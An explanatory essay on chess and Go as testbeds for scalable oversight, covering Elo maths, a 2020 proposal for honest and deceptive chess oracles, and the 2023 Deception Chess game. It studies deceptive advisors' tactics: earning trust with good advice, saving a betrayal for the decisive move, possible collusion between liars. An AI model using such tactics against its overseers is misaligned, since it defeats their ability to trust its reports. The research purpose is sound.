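# Chess and Go as tests of whether people can judge advice from stronger players

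## Why chess and Go can test a judge who is weaker than the advisor

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they could not produce, or fully check, alone. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers commonly use human ratings of its answers to train it to behave as they intend. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) notes that this technique assumes the rater can tell a right answer from a wrong one. That becomes doubtful once the system understands the subject better than the rater does. People will still have to decide whether to act on the system's work, and in most fields nobody can say afterwards whether the advice was good. For example, a company that follows an AI system's strategy and has a bad year never finds out how the strategy it rejected would have done.

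In chess and Go, an experimenter can check the quality of advice even when the judge is too weak to do so. In chess each side tries to trap the other's king; in Go the players place stones on a grid to surround territory. Neither game involves luck or hidden information, and both have engines (programs that play and evaluate positions, such as Stockfish for chess and KataGo for Go) that are stronger than any human. An experimenter can therefore have a weak player, the judge, play an opponent while a stronger player, the advisor, recommends moves. The judge has no engine and must decide what to play without knowing how one would evaluate the recommendations. After the game, the experimenter uses an engine to check which recommendations were good.

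The experimenter can also choose whether the advisor is honest and tries to help the judge win, or is deceptive and secretly tries to make the judge lose. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed chess for this purpose because chess programs already play at a superhuman level and bad advice can do no more harm than losing a game.

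### Ratings and the skill gap

How much weaker is the judge? Chess has an unusually good way of putting a number on this. The Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, summarises a player's results, and the difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 point, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal players (d = 0) each have an expected score of 50%. For a gap of 300 points, 10^(−0.75) is about 0.178, and 1/1.178 gives the stronger player an expected score of about 85%. That could mean 85 wins and 15 losses in a hundred games, or 70 wins and 30 draws; the formula does not distinguish between them. For a gap of 700 points, 10^(−1.75) is about 0.018, and the stronger player's expected score is about 98%. The official conversion table of the international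 chess federation, FIDE (2023), uses a slightly different curve and gives 85% and 99% for these gaps.

Ratings can only be compared within the group of players who produced them. Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human, was rated 2804 on the December 2026 list, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Engines are rated separately, from games against other engines. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 4093 in one chess variant and 3829 in another. Subtracting Carlsen's rating from either number would not measure the gap between him and the engine, because the two pools are separate. Stockfish's developers say it is almost impossible to rate the engine on the human scale, because some human would first have to play it long enough to collect a handful of draws and wins.

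The Elo gap between judge and advisor describes what would happen if they played each other, but the judge's job is to decide whom to believe. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure general ability and success at oversight separately. It had language models play games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from defeating the oversight, and fitted Elo ratings for each role. It then calculated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger in general ability, allowing a chain of intermediate overseers where that helped. The success rate was 9.4% in a simulated escape from a company's control and 51.7% in debate, where two strong systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. A chess player who is 400 points weaker expects to score about 9%. The same gap in ability can therefore be crippling or fairly mild,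 depending on what the overseer has to do. Researchers have to run the games to find out how often an advisor will fool a judge, because a pair of chess ratings isn't enough to predict it.

### Moves, centipawns and the answer key

Chess players write a move as a letter for the piece followed by the square where it lands. The columns run from a to h, starting at White's left, and the rows from 1 to 8, starting at White's side. Qd5 means the queen moves to the fourth column, fifth row. K stands for king, R for rook, B for bishop and N for knight. A pawn has no letter, so e4 is a pawn move. An x marks a capture (Qxd5) and a plus sign marks a check. A number in front is the move number.

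Engines measure an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. An evaluation of +150, which many programs display as +1.50, means that White's advantage is worth a pawn and a half. White can have this advantage with the same pieces as Black if White's are better placed. The unit used to track material quite closely. The Stockfish developers have since tied it to results, so that +1.00 now means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong engine, and 0.00 means an almost certain draw.

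Humans are much less dependable about turning an advantage into a win. The chess website Lichess uses a formula that it fitted to games between players with ratings around 2300, where c is the evaluation in centipawns:

win % = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208c)) − 1)

A lead of 100 centipawns comes out at about 59%. (This does not contradict Stockfish's 50%, since a level position starts at 50% on the Lichess scale and near zero on Stockfish's, where almost every such game is a draw.)

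Converting centipawns to winning chances matters for grading advice, because the effect of a centipawn loss depends on the position. Suppose a judge follows a recommendation that loses 300 centipawns. In a level position, this is a serious blunder that lowers the judge's winning chances from 50% to about 25%. If the judge was already ahead by 1,000 centipawns, the same loss lowers them from about 97.5% to 93%. Lichess also scores each move for accuracy, with 100% for the engine's preferred move. Its formula gives about 31% for the mistake in the level position and about 81% for the one made when ahead.

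By this measure, no move can improve a position, because the evaluation already includes the strongest available move. The player can only keep that value or lose some of it, so an experimenter grades advice by how much the player would have lost by following it. This grade doesn't measure difficulty. Lichess warns that Stockfish can assess whether a move is sound but not how hard it is for a person to find. Two judges can lose the same amount, one by overlooking a simple capture and the other by missing something a grandmaster would have missed.

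Engine verdicts are very reliable but not perfect. Stockfish saves time by discarding more than nine moves in ten, and it can miss a short forced checkmate until it searches deeply. Giving the engine more time on each disputed position reduces this risk.

### Is checking advice easier than producing it?

Much AI safety planning assumes that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, may be too slow if humans do all of it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes handing a growing share of this research to AI agents as a leading proposal for making superintelligent systems safe. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, argued for such a plan in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). In his view, people need only build an automated researcher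 good enough to produce most of the work, and then evaluate the results. If evaluating the research were as hard as doing it, the handover would save little time, and reviewers who could not have done the research would have no good way of recognising when it was wrong.

Leike's evidence comes from many fields. Customers can compare smartphones that they could never build. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes perhaps a thousand hours and reviewing it takes about twelve, yet separate committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Agreement is weaker evidence than correctness, since committees can make the same mistakes. Chess spectators can see who is ahead from the pieces and their placement, though Leike grants that placement can be difficult to evaluate. One exception is signatures, because it is easier to write your own than to tell whether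 a given squiggle is yours.

The judge needs to tell whether a move such as Qd5 is good before anyone has replied to it, which is much harder than seeing who is ahead. A player who could reliably tell whether any proposed chess move was the best one would need no advisor. A position usually offers between 20 and 40 legal moves, so the player could check each in turn and play the one that passed. Judging moves perfectly is therefore nearly as hard as playing perfectly, and a weak judge can do neither. Research is different because nobody can list all the possible papers and check them one by one. In chess, checking a move can become easier than finding it only if the judge gets more than the move itself, such as the expected continuation or a reason from the advisor, or an objection from a rival advisor.

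Leike also concedes that work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate, and mentions that superhuman Go programs have simple exploits. Critics think this concession undermines most of the argument. In a discussion of Leike's earlier proposal, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter objected that selecting for research that looks promising to a human reviewer also selects for research that fools the reviewer. Bowkis and colleagues raise the same worry without assuming malice. They argue that training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, so approval stops being good evidence of correctness. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, also begins with the problem of evaluating work from systems that are not working against people.

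I find it hard to see how argument alone could settle this.

Experiments can help if the right answers are known. One option is to use problems that can already be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception and flattery of the user, and the agents' best methods reduced them significantly. They write that it is hard to measure whether automation speeds up alignment research as a whole. Bowkis and colleagues recommend a different kind of test, using tasks that an expert can judge and a non-expert cannot. The expert's judgments serve as the right answers, and the experimenter measures which forms of help bring non-experts closer to them. Chess with a weak judge can be tested this way, with the engine as the expert. The match is imperfect because a chess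 move always has a definite value, even if nobody has calculated it, while the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues most have no clear criteria for success.

### Three questions to keep apart

The answer key shows whether the judge chose a good move at each decision. It measures this better than the result of the game does, since a judge who chose badly can still win if the opponent blunders. But good moves don't prove good judgement. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary method in which the judge simply believes whatever the AI system answers. Because current models usually answer correctly, this judge would score very well without exercising any oversight. Similarly, a chess player who always follows the engine's advice will play superbly if the engine is honest, but would follow a deceptive engine just as readily.

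One measure is whether the judge identified the deceptive advisor. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a related measure for oversight methods in general, which is how much better an AI system fares with the judge when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood. If the judge gives the truthful system's answer a probability of 0.8 and would give the lying system's answer 0.6, the advantage of honesty is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. A score of zero means that lying works as well as telling the truth. A judge can identify the deceiver and still play badly, since they may work out who is lying only after playing the losing move. Judges can also win without identifying the deceiver, as happened in one game from 2023 in which the judge trusted the wrong advisor.

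To find out whether the judge has become a better player, the experimenter has to take the advisor away and grade the moves the judge chooses alone, because someone can copy an engine's moves through a whole game without understanding any of them. Most of the evidence on learning comes from professional Go players, who have left a large record of games and have studied for years with engines that were not designed to deceive them.

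## The 2020 proposal for friendly and hostile chess oracles

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only by exchanging messages with people. The hope is that people could get useful answers from such a system before they know whether its goals match theirs, and that it could do little damage because they wouldn't fully trust it. Miller and colleagues think this approach is only moderately promising and would probably work for a short time at best. They proposed chess as a way to practise using oracles. They call the judge the "advisee" and the honest and deceptive advisors "friendly" and "anti-aligned" oracles.

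The judge plays a game against an opponent of about equal strength. Before the game, a random draw gives the judge one advisor, which is either honest or deceptive throughout. The judge knows the odds of the draw but not the result. Before every move, the advisor sends a message, which could be one move, several moves, or moves with reasons. Miller and colleagues choose the odds so that a judge who always obeyed the advisor would do worse than one who always ignored it, so the judge has to tell good advice from bad to benefit from the advisor.

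### Training the four players

Miller and colleagues suspected that the methods behind existing chess programs could produce these advisors. They took as their model AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that started with only the rules of chess and improved by playing against itself. AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish in a 100-game match, winning 28 games and drawing 72.

The chess proposal needs four players: a judge, an opponent, an honest advisor and a deceptive advisor. All four would begin as programs, because the training takes millions of games. The advisors would have more computing power, making them stronger than the judge. The judge and the honest advisor would learn from the judge's wins, and the deceptive advisor from the judge's losses. Each would adapt to the others, so the deceptive advisor would learn which bad moves the judge accepts while the judge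 learned which recommendations to doubt. Once the advisors were good enough, humans could take the judge's place, and the advisors could learn from those games too.

If the judge and the opponent are equally strong, any advantage from the advice shows up in the score. Both could start as copies of one trained program, but practice with advisors would probably change how the judge plays on its own. The researchers would then have to test the two without an advisor and adjust their computing power until they were equally strong.

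The opponent would train separately, by playing against itself, with no information about the advisors. Otherwise it might adapt its play to the advice, the advisors might adapt in turn, and the results would be much harder to interpret. An opponent that adapted would also be a worse model of the situation Miller and colleagues care about. They expect people to start by asking a powerful oracle about the natural world, which doesn't behave differently when someone has an advisor.

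To find out whether the advice influences the judge at all, they would have the judge choose a move before hearing it. The judge could then only keep that move or switch to one the advisor proposed. Comparing the two moves with an engine would also show what the switch gained or lost.

### How likely must honesty be?

After training, the researchers would look for the probability of honesty below which the judge ignores the advisor completely. Miller and colleagues say a threshold of 40% would be worse news than one of 20%. The higher the threshold, the surer people would have to be of a powerful system's intentions before they could get any use out of it.

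The threshold is easy to calculate for a judge who cannot evaluate advice at all. Let p be the probability that the advisor is honest. Suppose that following honest advice raises the judge's chance of winning by g, compared with the judge's own move, and that following deceptive advice lowers it by l. Following the advice pays on average if

p × g > (1 − p) × l

or, rearranged,

p / (1 − p) > l / g

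The left side is the odds that the advisor is honest. If good advice adds 5 percentage points and bad advice subtracts 20, those odds must be better than 4 to 1, so p must be above 0.8. A judge who is 75% sure that the advisor is honest should still ignore the advice.

The threshold can also be very low. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a prize is behind one of N doors, the advisor knows which one, and the judge may open one door. A judge who guesses wins with probability 1/N, so bad advice can lower the chance of winning by at most 1/N, while good advice raises it by 1 − 1/N. Under the rule, the judge should follow the advice whenever p is greater than 1/N, so with 100 doors the judge should follow an advisor who is 98% likely to be lying.

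Nearly hopeless chess positions work the same way. If the judge has a 2% chance of winning, bad advice can lower that by at most 2 percentage points. If good advice would raise it by 10, the judge should follow the advice whenever the probability that it is good is above 2/12, or about 17%. Miller and colleagues don't want these cases to count as evidence of good judgement, because the judge has so little to lose. They suggest tracking the judge's estimate of its winning chances alongside its decisions to switch moves. Another option is a version of Go in which the judge tries to maximise the final score, because a player who is already losing can still lose by more.

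*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) suggests realistic values of g by measuring the value of a small amount of honest help. Keren set Stockfish to a rating of 1500, had it play itself, and let a helper rated 3190 choose one move for White. White's average score without help was 0.515. A helper that intervened at a random moment made no improvement (0.512). One that compared the gain from intervening now with the expected gain from waiting raised the score to 0.705. Keren puts the figure for human players nearer 0.63, because they waste more of their advantages.

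So a well-timed move might be worth about 12 points to a human judge. By the Lichess formula, a 300-centipawn blunder in a level position loses about 25. Using these as g and l gives a threshold of 25/37, or about 68%. This is rough because Lichess fitted its formula to much stronger players and a deceptive advisor might induce a worse blunder. More importantly, Keren's result shows that g varies between positions. Most of the value of advice, and presumably most of the danger, comes in a few positions.

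The threshold that Miller and colleagues want to measure should be lower than the one in the formula, because their judge can evaluate some of the advice. A judge might accept a move that visibly wins a piece and reject one that it doesn't understand. If blindly following advice helps only when the advisor is more than 80% likely to be honest, but a trained judge still benefits from an advisor who is 40% likely to be honest, the difference comes from the judge's ability to evaluate advice, which scalable oversight depends on.

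### Learning from the advice itself

The judge starts with the odds of the draw and should revise them after each recommendation. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(this advice | honest) / P(this advice | deceptive)

Suppose p is 0.6, so the odds are 1.5, and the judge thinks an honest advisor would recommend this move with probability 0.9 and a deceptive one with probability 0.3. The odds triple to 4.5 and p rises to about 0.82, which is just enough to follow the advice in the 5-and-20 example. If the two probabilities were reversed, the odds would fall to 0.5 and p to about 0.33.

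Now suppose the deceptive advisor always recommends exactly what the honest one would. The two probabilities are equal, so the judge learns nothing about which advisor it has, but this does no harm because all the advice is good. The deceptive advisor can hurt the judge only by departing from the honest advice, and each departure risks revealing that it is deceptive.

It doesn't have to depart often. If it gives harmful advice a fraction q of the time and imitates the honest advisor otherwise, the average gain from following is

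g − (1 − p) × q × (g + l)

With g = 5, l = 20 and an even chance that the advisor is honest, this is positive as long as q is below 0.4, so the judge can gain on average by following the advice blindly. But a deceptive advisor chooses when to lie. It can give sound advice in 30 quiet positions and save the bad move for the position that decides the game, where l is much larger than 20.

Economists have studied this pattern for decades. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust a person with uncertain motives. People become credible by being reliably useful, and they sometimes benefit from exploiting that reputation. A record of good advice is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it looks, especially if little was at stake when the advisor gave it.

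### Why the deceptive advisor's job is hard

An obviously bad recommendation would expose the deceptive advisor, and the judge would stop listening. Miller and colleagues expect the advisor to steer the game towards positions where a move looks good but turns out badly a few moves later. Besides playing well, the advisor needs a model of human psychology to predict which moves will look good to people.

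A hostile oracle faces two risks. The judge may notice the flaw in a plan before it does any damage, for example because the opponent fails to exploit it. The good advice the oracle gives to win trust may also put the judge in such a strong position that the judge can win without further help.

Miller and colleagues illustrate the second risk with another game about doors. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. The judge opens two doors in turn and hears a recommendation before each. An honest advisor recommends the door with the great prize first, which a deceptive advisor would never do because no later trick could make up for giving that prize away. A judge who finds the great prize can therefore trust the second recommendation. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, meaning that the two types of advisor behave differently and so reveal which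 they are.

This no longer works if one door hides a trap. The trap goes off only if the judge opens that door second, and its harm far outweighs the benefit of the great prize. The deceptive advisor will therefore give away the prize so that the judge trusts its advice on the second door. It would copy anything an honest advisor could do to earn that trust.

Chess seems to lie between these games. A single blunder can throw away a winning position, as in the game with the trap. But the further ahead the judge is, the larger the blunder has to be, and large blunders are easier to spot. A weak judge may overlook even those, so the same chess game could resemble the game with the trap for a beginner and the simpler game for an expert.

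### Why honesty is hard to prove

The honest advisor has to recommend good moves and also persuade the judge that they are good. Very strong moves can look strange to humans. Miller and colleagues give the example of endgames that computers have solved completely, where perfect play sometimes looks weird. An explanation may not help much, because the deceptive advisor can offer one too. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) found that the sequences of moves behind engine recommendations are often too difficult for most players, particularly non-experts. A judge may therefore be unable to check a move by following the sequence behind it.

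The honest advisor might therefore prefer a weaker move that the judge will accept. Morris (2001) modeled this kind of incentive in *Political Correctness*. An advisor with useful but imperfect information reports it to a decision maker, who then acts and sees the truth. A good advisor wants what the decision maker wants, while a bad one always pushes in the same direction. Any report in that direction damages the advisor's reputation, even if it turns out to be correct, because bad advisors make such reports more often. A good advisor may therefore lie now in order to be heard later. If reputation matters enough, the reports convey no information.

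Unlike Morris's bad advisor, the deceptive chess advisor does not always push the judge in the same direction. But if judges associate strange moves with deception, an honest advisor has the same reason to avoid them as in Morris's model, and the judge misses some of the best advice.

Simpler advice doesn't always lead to worse results, though. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) compared Stockfish's preferred move with the move predicted to give a player of a particular rating the best result. That prediction accounts for the mistakes the player is likely to make afterwards. Twenty people played 600 games, each starting after one of these moves or a typical human move. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the move chosen for their level, and in the weakest group it beat Stockfish's move by more than 35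 percentage points. Players above 2000 did equally well with both.

The researchers chose positions where they expected a large difference. In simulations from random positions, the advantage was only about 2 points for players rated 800 and 0.3 for those rated 2400. The researchers also made the recommended move for the player, so the study did not test whether players would trust the advice. It still complicates using an engine as the answer key, because an honest advisor may help a weak judge most by recommending a move that Stockfish would rate lower.

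*Three-Body Alignment*, a 2026 paper that cites the 2020 proposal, describes a method for bringing a chess system's explanations closer to those of grandmasters. It reports that the method succeeded on average but made the system's moves measurably worse.

### Has anyone built the oracles?

Six years after the proposal, nobody seems to have published a pair of honest and deceptive chess advisors trained this way, so the threshold remains unmeasured. The closest human test is the 2023 game in *Deception Chess*, which used people as advisors. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) found that warning a team of language models about a possible deceiver made it play worse chess when all its members were honest.

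In the 2021 workshop version of the proposal, Miller and colleagues write that the oracle approach would look less promising if players could not use such advisors to improve their chess. They also warn that developers who outsmart a chess oracle might wrongly conclude that they could handle a much more general system. The training would not help against an oracle that could manipulate people into acting against their own interests in ways they would normally resist.

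Simulating a human judge during training is easier now than it was in 2020. Narayanan and colleagues trained a single model on 256 million positions from Lichess games to predict the moves and results of players rated from 400 to 2800. A model like this could choose the judge's first move. It could not predict whether the judge would switch moves after hearing the advice, because ordinary games contain no record of how people respond to an advisor who may be lying. Researchers would have to collect that data by having people play with such advisors.

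## The first deception chess game: a win with the wrong advisor trusted

In October 2023 Zane, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, asked for volunteers for a chess experiment that needed no trained oracles. The idea came from a Facebook post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades. He suggested giving a chess player advice from three experts, two of them lying, to see whether the player did better than usual. The experiment might indicate whether humans can "have AI do their alignment homework", which would require them to recognize sound research produced by AI systems they cannot trust.

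In *Advisor games*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already described a similar test for any task that machines do better than people. In every round, a friendly advisor and an adversarial one each propose a decision. The human judge doesn't know which advisor is which, but can question both before accepting one proposal. Christiano wanted to define what it means to understand a machine's decision. He argues that if you understand why a decision is good, you can tell it from a bad one by looking at the explanations, without trying both. The judge succeeds by making good decisions however the adversarial advisor behaves, and doesn't need to work out which advisor is adversarial.

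Such a test is only interesting if the judge can't do the task alone. Christiano suggests weakening the judge where necessary, for example by having someone without medical training choose between two diagnoses. In chess, recruiting a weak player is enough.

### The rules

In Zane's version, player A is the judge, player B is the opponent, and three player Cs are the advisors. B should normally beat A, and the advisors should normally beat B, so that A would lose alone but could win by following good advice. One advisor, chosen at random, is honest and the other two are deceptive, and A isn't told which is which. The advisors may explain their recommendations but may not use engines. Zane wanted A to hear the advisors' own reasoning (or lies about it), and an advisor who passes on an engine's move may not know why it is good. He also ruled out playing out disputed moves.

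With two liars among three advisors, a majority vote is nearly useless, because any two advisors who agree include at least one liar, and the third could be the honest one or the other liar. A unanimous recommendation is more useful because the honest advisor supports it.

One commenter questioned the choice of a strong opponent. If A loses to someone who usually beats A, the liars may not have caused the loss. Losing to an opponent whom A normally beats would be much stronger evidence that the liars succeeded, although a win would prove little. The commenter suggested running the experiment both ways. Zane's choice makes sense if the aim is to test whether advice helps at all, but it makes the liars' success hard to measure.

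### Controls that nobody reported

Several people who answered Zane's request wanted to know how the players would do without any deception. The simplest control is to have A play B, and B play the advisors, with no advice. One commenter recommended fast games for this, because nine ten-minute games give far more information about relative strength than one ninety-minute game, and wanted to repeat them after the experiment in case A had improved. Another suggestion was to have the advisors write explanations during their control games against B, since explaining moves takes time and effort.

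A further control would give A three honest advisors, because advice from several people can do harm even if everyone means well. For example, A might follow one advisor in the opening, reach a position that the second advisor doesn't know, and then follow the second advisor's next suggestion. The result would be a muddle that neither advisor would have played alone.

This control could also show how much suspicion hurts play, if some of the judges with three honest advisors believed that two were lying. For the all-honest team of AI agents that Le Mercier and colleagues tested, suspicion lowered the median final advantage by about 150 centipawns.

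Zane replied that he planned to test the players against each other beforehand. *Deception Chess*, his report on the first game, contains no results from such tests or from a game with three honest advisors.

### The players

Zane published that report in November 2023, nine days after his request for volunteers. The judge was a player called Alex. Zane was the honest advisor, and two other forum users, Aphyer and Adam Yedidia, were the deceptive ones. Someone else drew the roles and told each advisor their role in private.

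Zane put Alex at very roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation (USCF) scale and the advisors at 1500 to 1600. The opponent was Komodo 12, a computer player on Chess.com. The site rated it 1600, but Zane thought the site's bots had inflated ratings and estimated 1200 to 1300 on the USCF scale. Using the midpoint of each range puts the opponent about 400 points above Alex and 300 below the advisors.

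The group would have liked an opponent that always beat Alex and always lost to the advisors, but the 700-point rating gap between Alex and the advisors was too small for that. Under the Elo formula, an opponent exactly halfway between them would score on average about 88% against Alex and 12% against an advisor. With a gap of 1,200 points, those figures would be about 97% and 3%.

The game lasted 37 moves and about two and a half hours, or roughly four minutes per move. Komodo replied within seconds, so nearly all of that time went on discussion. All four humans talked in a single online chat, so every advisor could hear what the others recommended and argue against it. Alex posted a screenshot there after each move.

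### Four decisions

Alex played White. Aphyer and Adam knew the opening better than Zane did, and they gave good advice at first because bad advice would have exposed them at once. On move 7, Adam suggested a bishop move that the group rejected as too risky. He later suspected that the suggestion had given him away, although the engine rated the move about as highly as the one Alex played. By move 16, Alex was a pawn ahead.

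**17.d6.** Adam, a dishonest advisor, recommended advancing a pawn to d6, and he met little resistance. Zane, the honest advisor, looked at two possible replies and found that White would do well after both, but missed the one Komodo played, 17…b6, which attacked the bishop protecting the pawn. According to the engine, d6 was White's first big mistake, and Alex should now have retreated and given up the pawn. Alex instead followed Zane's advice to push it another square, which made matters worse. The advisors had nearly agreed on d6, but that didn't protect Alex because Zane couldn't see what was wrong with the move.

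Four moves later, Zane recommended moving the queen forward to d5, and Adam supported him. Aphyer objected that Black might trap the queen there and that Zane was probably suggesting the move to help Black. Alex believed Aphyer and played the more cautious 21.Qd3.

Aphyer had made the objection up. He thought Qd5 was clearly the best move and wanted Alex to play something weaker and Zane to look dishonest. But the engine later showed that Qd3 was the best move and that Black really could have trapped the queen. White's own pawns stood on c4 and e4, so the queen's only way back from d5 was straight down the board. Black could have blocked that route by moving a bishop to e3 with check and then to d4. The lie saved Alex from what Aphyer called a potentially game-losing blunder and made Alex trust Aphyer more.

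Around move 27, Adam began recommending Kh1, which would move Alex's king into the corner. Everyone else thought it was a bad move, but Adam kept suggesting it. He explained afterwards that he hadn't felt able to back down. An honest advisor would know that the other two were liars, so neither their disapproval nor the opinion of a much weaker player would change his mind. Only a concrete refutation would, and nobody had offered one. A commenter pointed out that an honest advisor could have stood by Kh1 while naming another acceptable move. Adam doubted that any of this made much difference, because he thought Alex had almost stopped trusting him by then.

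Black then gave away a pawn and made another simple mistake. Zane recommended 30.f7, a pawn push that would attack Black's king and queen at once. Black would have to capture the pawn or lose the queen. After the capture, White could trade off the queens and rooks, leaving each side with a bishop and White a pawn ahead. Zane thought this endgame was simply winning, but the others distrusted a move that gave up a pawn, and Alex played 30.Qc6. He pushed the pawn to f7 on the next move, and with his queen on c6, this won Black's queen for a rook and the pawn.

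Zane gives no engine evaluation for Kh1 or 30.f7, so the only evidence on whether those two decisions were right is what the players thought. Anyone with the moves and Stockfish could check them.

The players stopped after move 37, when Alex had a queen and six pawns against a rook and four pawns. Adam had already admitted to being a liar and resigned. Aphyer resigned in a private message, so Zane could ask Alex whom he trusted before revealing the answer. Alex gave a 70% probability that Aphyer was the honest advisor.

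### How the judge chose

Alex tried to judge the moves rather than the advisors. He didn't set tests to expose the liars, but he noticed who had recommended a move when it left him in a bad position, as 17.d6 did. He treated agreement among all three advisors as a strong signal. Because he knew someone was deceiving him, he avoided positions that looked risky even if most of the advisors wanted them, and he gave 21.Qd5 as an example. He believed he had played only moves that at least one advisor recommended.

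He also felt he was playing better than usual. The advisors kept proposing moves that he could recognise as good but would never have considered, and he found it much easier to compare their proposals than to find a move himself. He thought the game didn't refute the assumption behind OpenAI's alignment plan, that evaluating work is easier than producing it, but he doubted the result would hold for a larger skill gap.

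Alex's impression is plausible, since three candidate moves are easier to think about than thirty, but it is weaker evidence for the assumption than it looks. If most of the recommendations were good, a judge who picked an advisor at random before each move would also have played better than usual. Comparing Alex with such a judge would show how much his own evaluations added. At move 21, the one decision where the engine clearly favoured his choice, he was right to be cautious, but he was relying on a warning that its author believed to be false.

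Adam had confessed by the time Alex guessed which advisor was honest. That left Zane and Aphyer, and Alex put only 30% on Zane, the right one. Adam faced the same choice, since he knew that he was a liar himself, and by the end he was 90% sure that Zane was honest. He had followed the same conversation as Alex with a much better understanding of chess, but he also knew what it was like to be lying in it, which may have helped him just as much.

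Alex may not have reasoned badly. If he had checked move 21 with an engine during the game, he would have learned that Aphyer's objection was correct and that Zane and Adam had both recommended a blunder, and he should have trusted Aphyer even more. An engine can show which advice was good, but good advice is only weak evidence of honesty when honest advisors make mistakes and liars sometimes help by accident.

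A good recommendation is weak evidence that an advisor is honest. In an invented example, an honest advisor recommends the better of two moves 80% of the time, and a liar who is still building trust recommends it 70% of the time. Each good recommendation multiplies the odds of honesty by 8/7, so a judge who starts at 50% would be at about 53% after one and only 79% after ten in a row.

### Why the liars failed

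Aphyer had planned to win Alex's trust by being almost entirely honest, and then betray him. The first part worked very well. Aphyer recalled that on one move, Zane and Adam both recommended the same option. Aphyer said it was fine but that another was also possible, and Alex played Aphyer's alternative without telling anyone or waiting for the others to comment.

Aphyer never carried out the betrayal, having expected Komodo to resist more strongly. Komodo gave away material in the opening and collapsed after move 25. Aphyer steered Alex towards slightly weaker moves but did no real damage, and thought that another 15 moves would quite likely have been enough to sabotage him. Miller and colleagues had foreseen that a hostile oracle might help too much while winning trust, but an oracle that delays its betrayal also has to guess how long the game will last.

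Adam lied earlier and more openly. His recommendation of 17.d6 was the only successful sabotage the report describes, and Aphyer conceded that this approach worked better. But Adam lost his credibility, so nobody was listening when he later urged Kh1. The two liars don't seem to have coordinated. They learned their roles in private, and Adam was still unsure at the end which of the others was honest. At move 21 he argued for Qd5 while Aphyer argued against it. If they had worked together, one could have exposed the other's bad moves to gain trust for a single decisive lie.

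Aphyer concluded that he had played the role too badly for us to learn much about a superhuman AI from the game. Weak adversaries are also a problem under Christiano's standard for a solution, which requires a method for judging advice to work against any adversarial advisor the research community can come up with. Researchers can accept a method only provisionally, after people have tried hard to build an adversary that beats it. Alex's method faced one liar he had stopped trusting and another who was still waiting for a chance to sabotage him.

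### Good moves that look suspicious

Zane learned, uncomfortably, that he could say what he believed throughout the game and still have Alex trust him less than a liar. His greatest mistake was supporting 21.Qd5. He still believed in the rejected move 30.f7, but everyone was naturally suspicious of giving up a pawn for an advantage that would only appear later. A weak player may be unable to tell such a sacrifice from sabotage when choosing a move.

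He wondered whether he should have kept quiet about moves like this, even when he thought they were right, and recommended ones Alex would accept. Morris's model of advisors who care about their reputation predicts this temptation. Zane thought it very risky to help someone by being less than honest with them, and doubted that he could have done it well. If the advisor were an AI system, people would also be relying on a system that decides for itself when to withhold the truth for their own good, which would be hard to distinguish from the deception they are trying to detect.

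One commenter suggested that the honest advisor could name the move they think is best, admit that it looks suspicious, and recommend a safer one to protect the player in case the advisor is lying.

A liar could say the same words, so the method depends on whether the judge can check the safer move. If a player rated 850 can see that the move is good, a liar who recommends it does no harm. Otherwise, the judge must again decide whom to trust. Even when the method works, the judge gives up whatever the better move would have gained. On move 30 that may have been nothing, since Alex's alternative won quickly. But in a position where the only winning move looks strange, the judge could miss the win by playing a safer-looking one.

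### What one win can prove

At 400 points below Komodo, Alex could expect to score about 9% without advice, and his chance of winning was at most that. If the advice raised his play to the advisors' level, he would be 300 points stronger than Komodo and could expect to score about 85%. Ignoring draws, his win was therefore about nine times as likely if he played at the advisors' level as if the advice did nothing. For a single game, that is decent evidence that the advice helped.

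But it depends heavily on the estimate of Komodo's strength. Aphyer complained about how badly Komodo played, which suggests the estimate may have been too high. If Komodo was closer to 1000, Alex could have expected to score about 30% alone and an advisor about 96%, so advisor-level play would make the win only about three times as likely. A few quick games between Alex and Komodo would have largely settled this.

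The advice may also have helped in only a few places. In Keren's engine games, two well-timed moves from the helper raised White's average score from 0.515 to 0.822, while five moves at random moments raised it only to 0.585. So a judge can do well by accepting good advice once or twice when it matters most and ignoring the rest. Alex's best chance to do this may have been move 21, when the good advice came from a dishonest advisor who was trying to make him lose.

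The win is hardly any evidence that Alex could detect deception, because the liars gave mostly good advice. A judge who saw through them and a judge who trusted them would both have been likely to win. To test detection directly, researchers would need to ask many judges to name the honest advisor and compare their success rate with the one in three expected from guessing. Guessing would produce three correct answers in a row only once in 27 attempts, so the test needn't take long if judges are good at detecting deception.

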